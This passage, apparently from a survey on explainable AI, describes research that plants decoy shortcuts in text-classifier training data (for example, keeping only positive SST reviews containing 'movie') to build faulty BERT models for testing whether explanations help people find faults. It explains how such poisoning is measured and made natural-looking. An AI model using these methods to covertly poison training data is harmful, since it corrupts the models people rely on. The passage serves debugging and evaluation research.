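A fairer comparison would give people text classifiers with realistic faults that the researchers know about. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, proposed a shared collection of such classifiers. To create one, researchers plant a shortcut, or decoy, in the training data. Two quantities describe a decoy d:

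coverage = (texts containing d) / (all texts)

productivity = (texts containing d that have its most common label) / (texts containing d).

A model is more likely to learn a decoy if both are high. To check whether a model learned the decoy, the researchers compare it with one trained on the original data. If it did, it should do substantially worse than the other model on the original texts.

The decoy should also look natural. An earlier study inserted the word "text" into positive film reviews and "video" into negative ones, which produced ungrammatical sentences that anyone might notice. Idahl and colleagues instead removed every negative review containing "movie" from SST. The remaining sentences were all genuine, but "movie" now appeared only with positive labels, giving it a productivity of 1. When a BERT model was trained on this data, its accuracy on test sentences containing "movie"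 fell to 47.5%, about the level of guessing.

Fewer than 3.3% of the sentences contained the decoy, which makes finding it a realistic problem. Someone who read ten randomly chosen explanations would have at most about a 28% chance of seeing one containing "movie". Many earlier experiments avoided this difficulty by showing people only examples that contained the fault. Idahl and colleagues want a benchmark to measure whether people find a fault and how quickly.

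No finished benchmark of this kind seems to exist for text. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) comes close. It generates many training sets, plants a fault in about half of them, trains a model on each, and tests whether explanations reveal which models are faulty. But its users are simulated, and it tests planted faults on tabular data instead of text.
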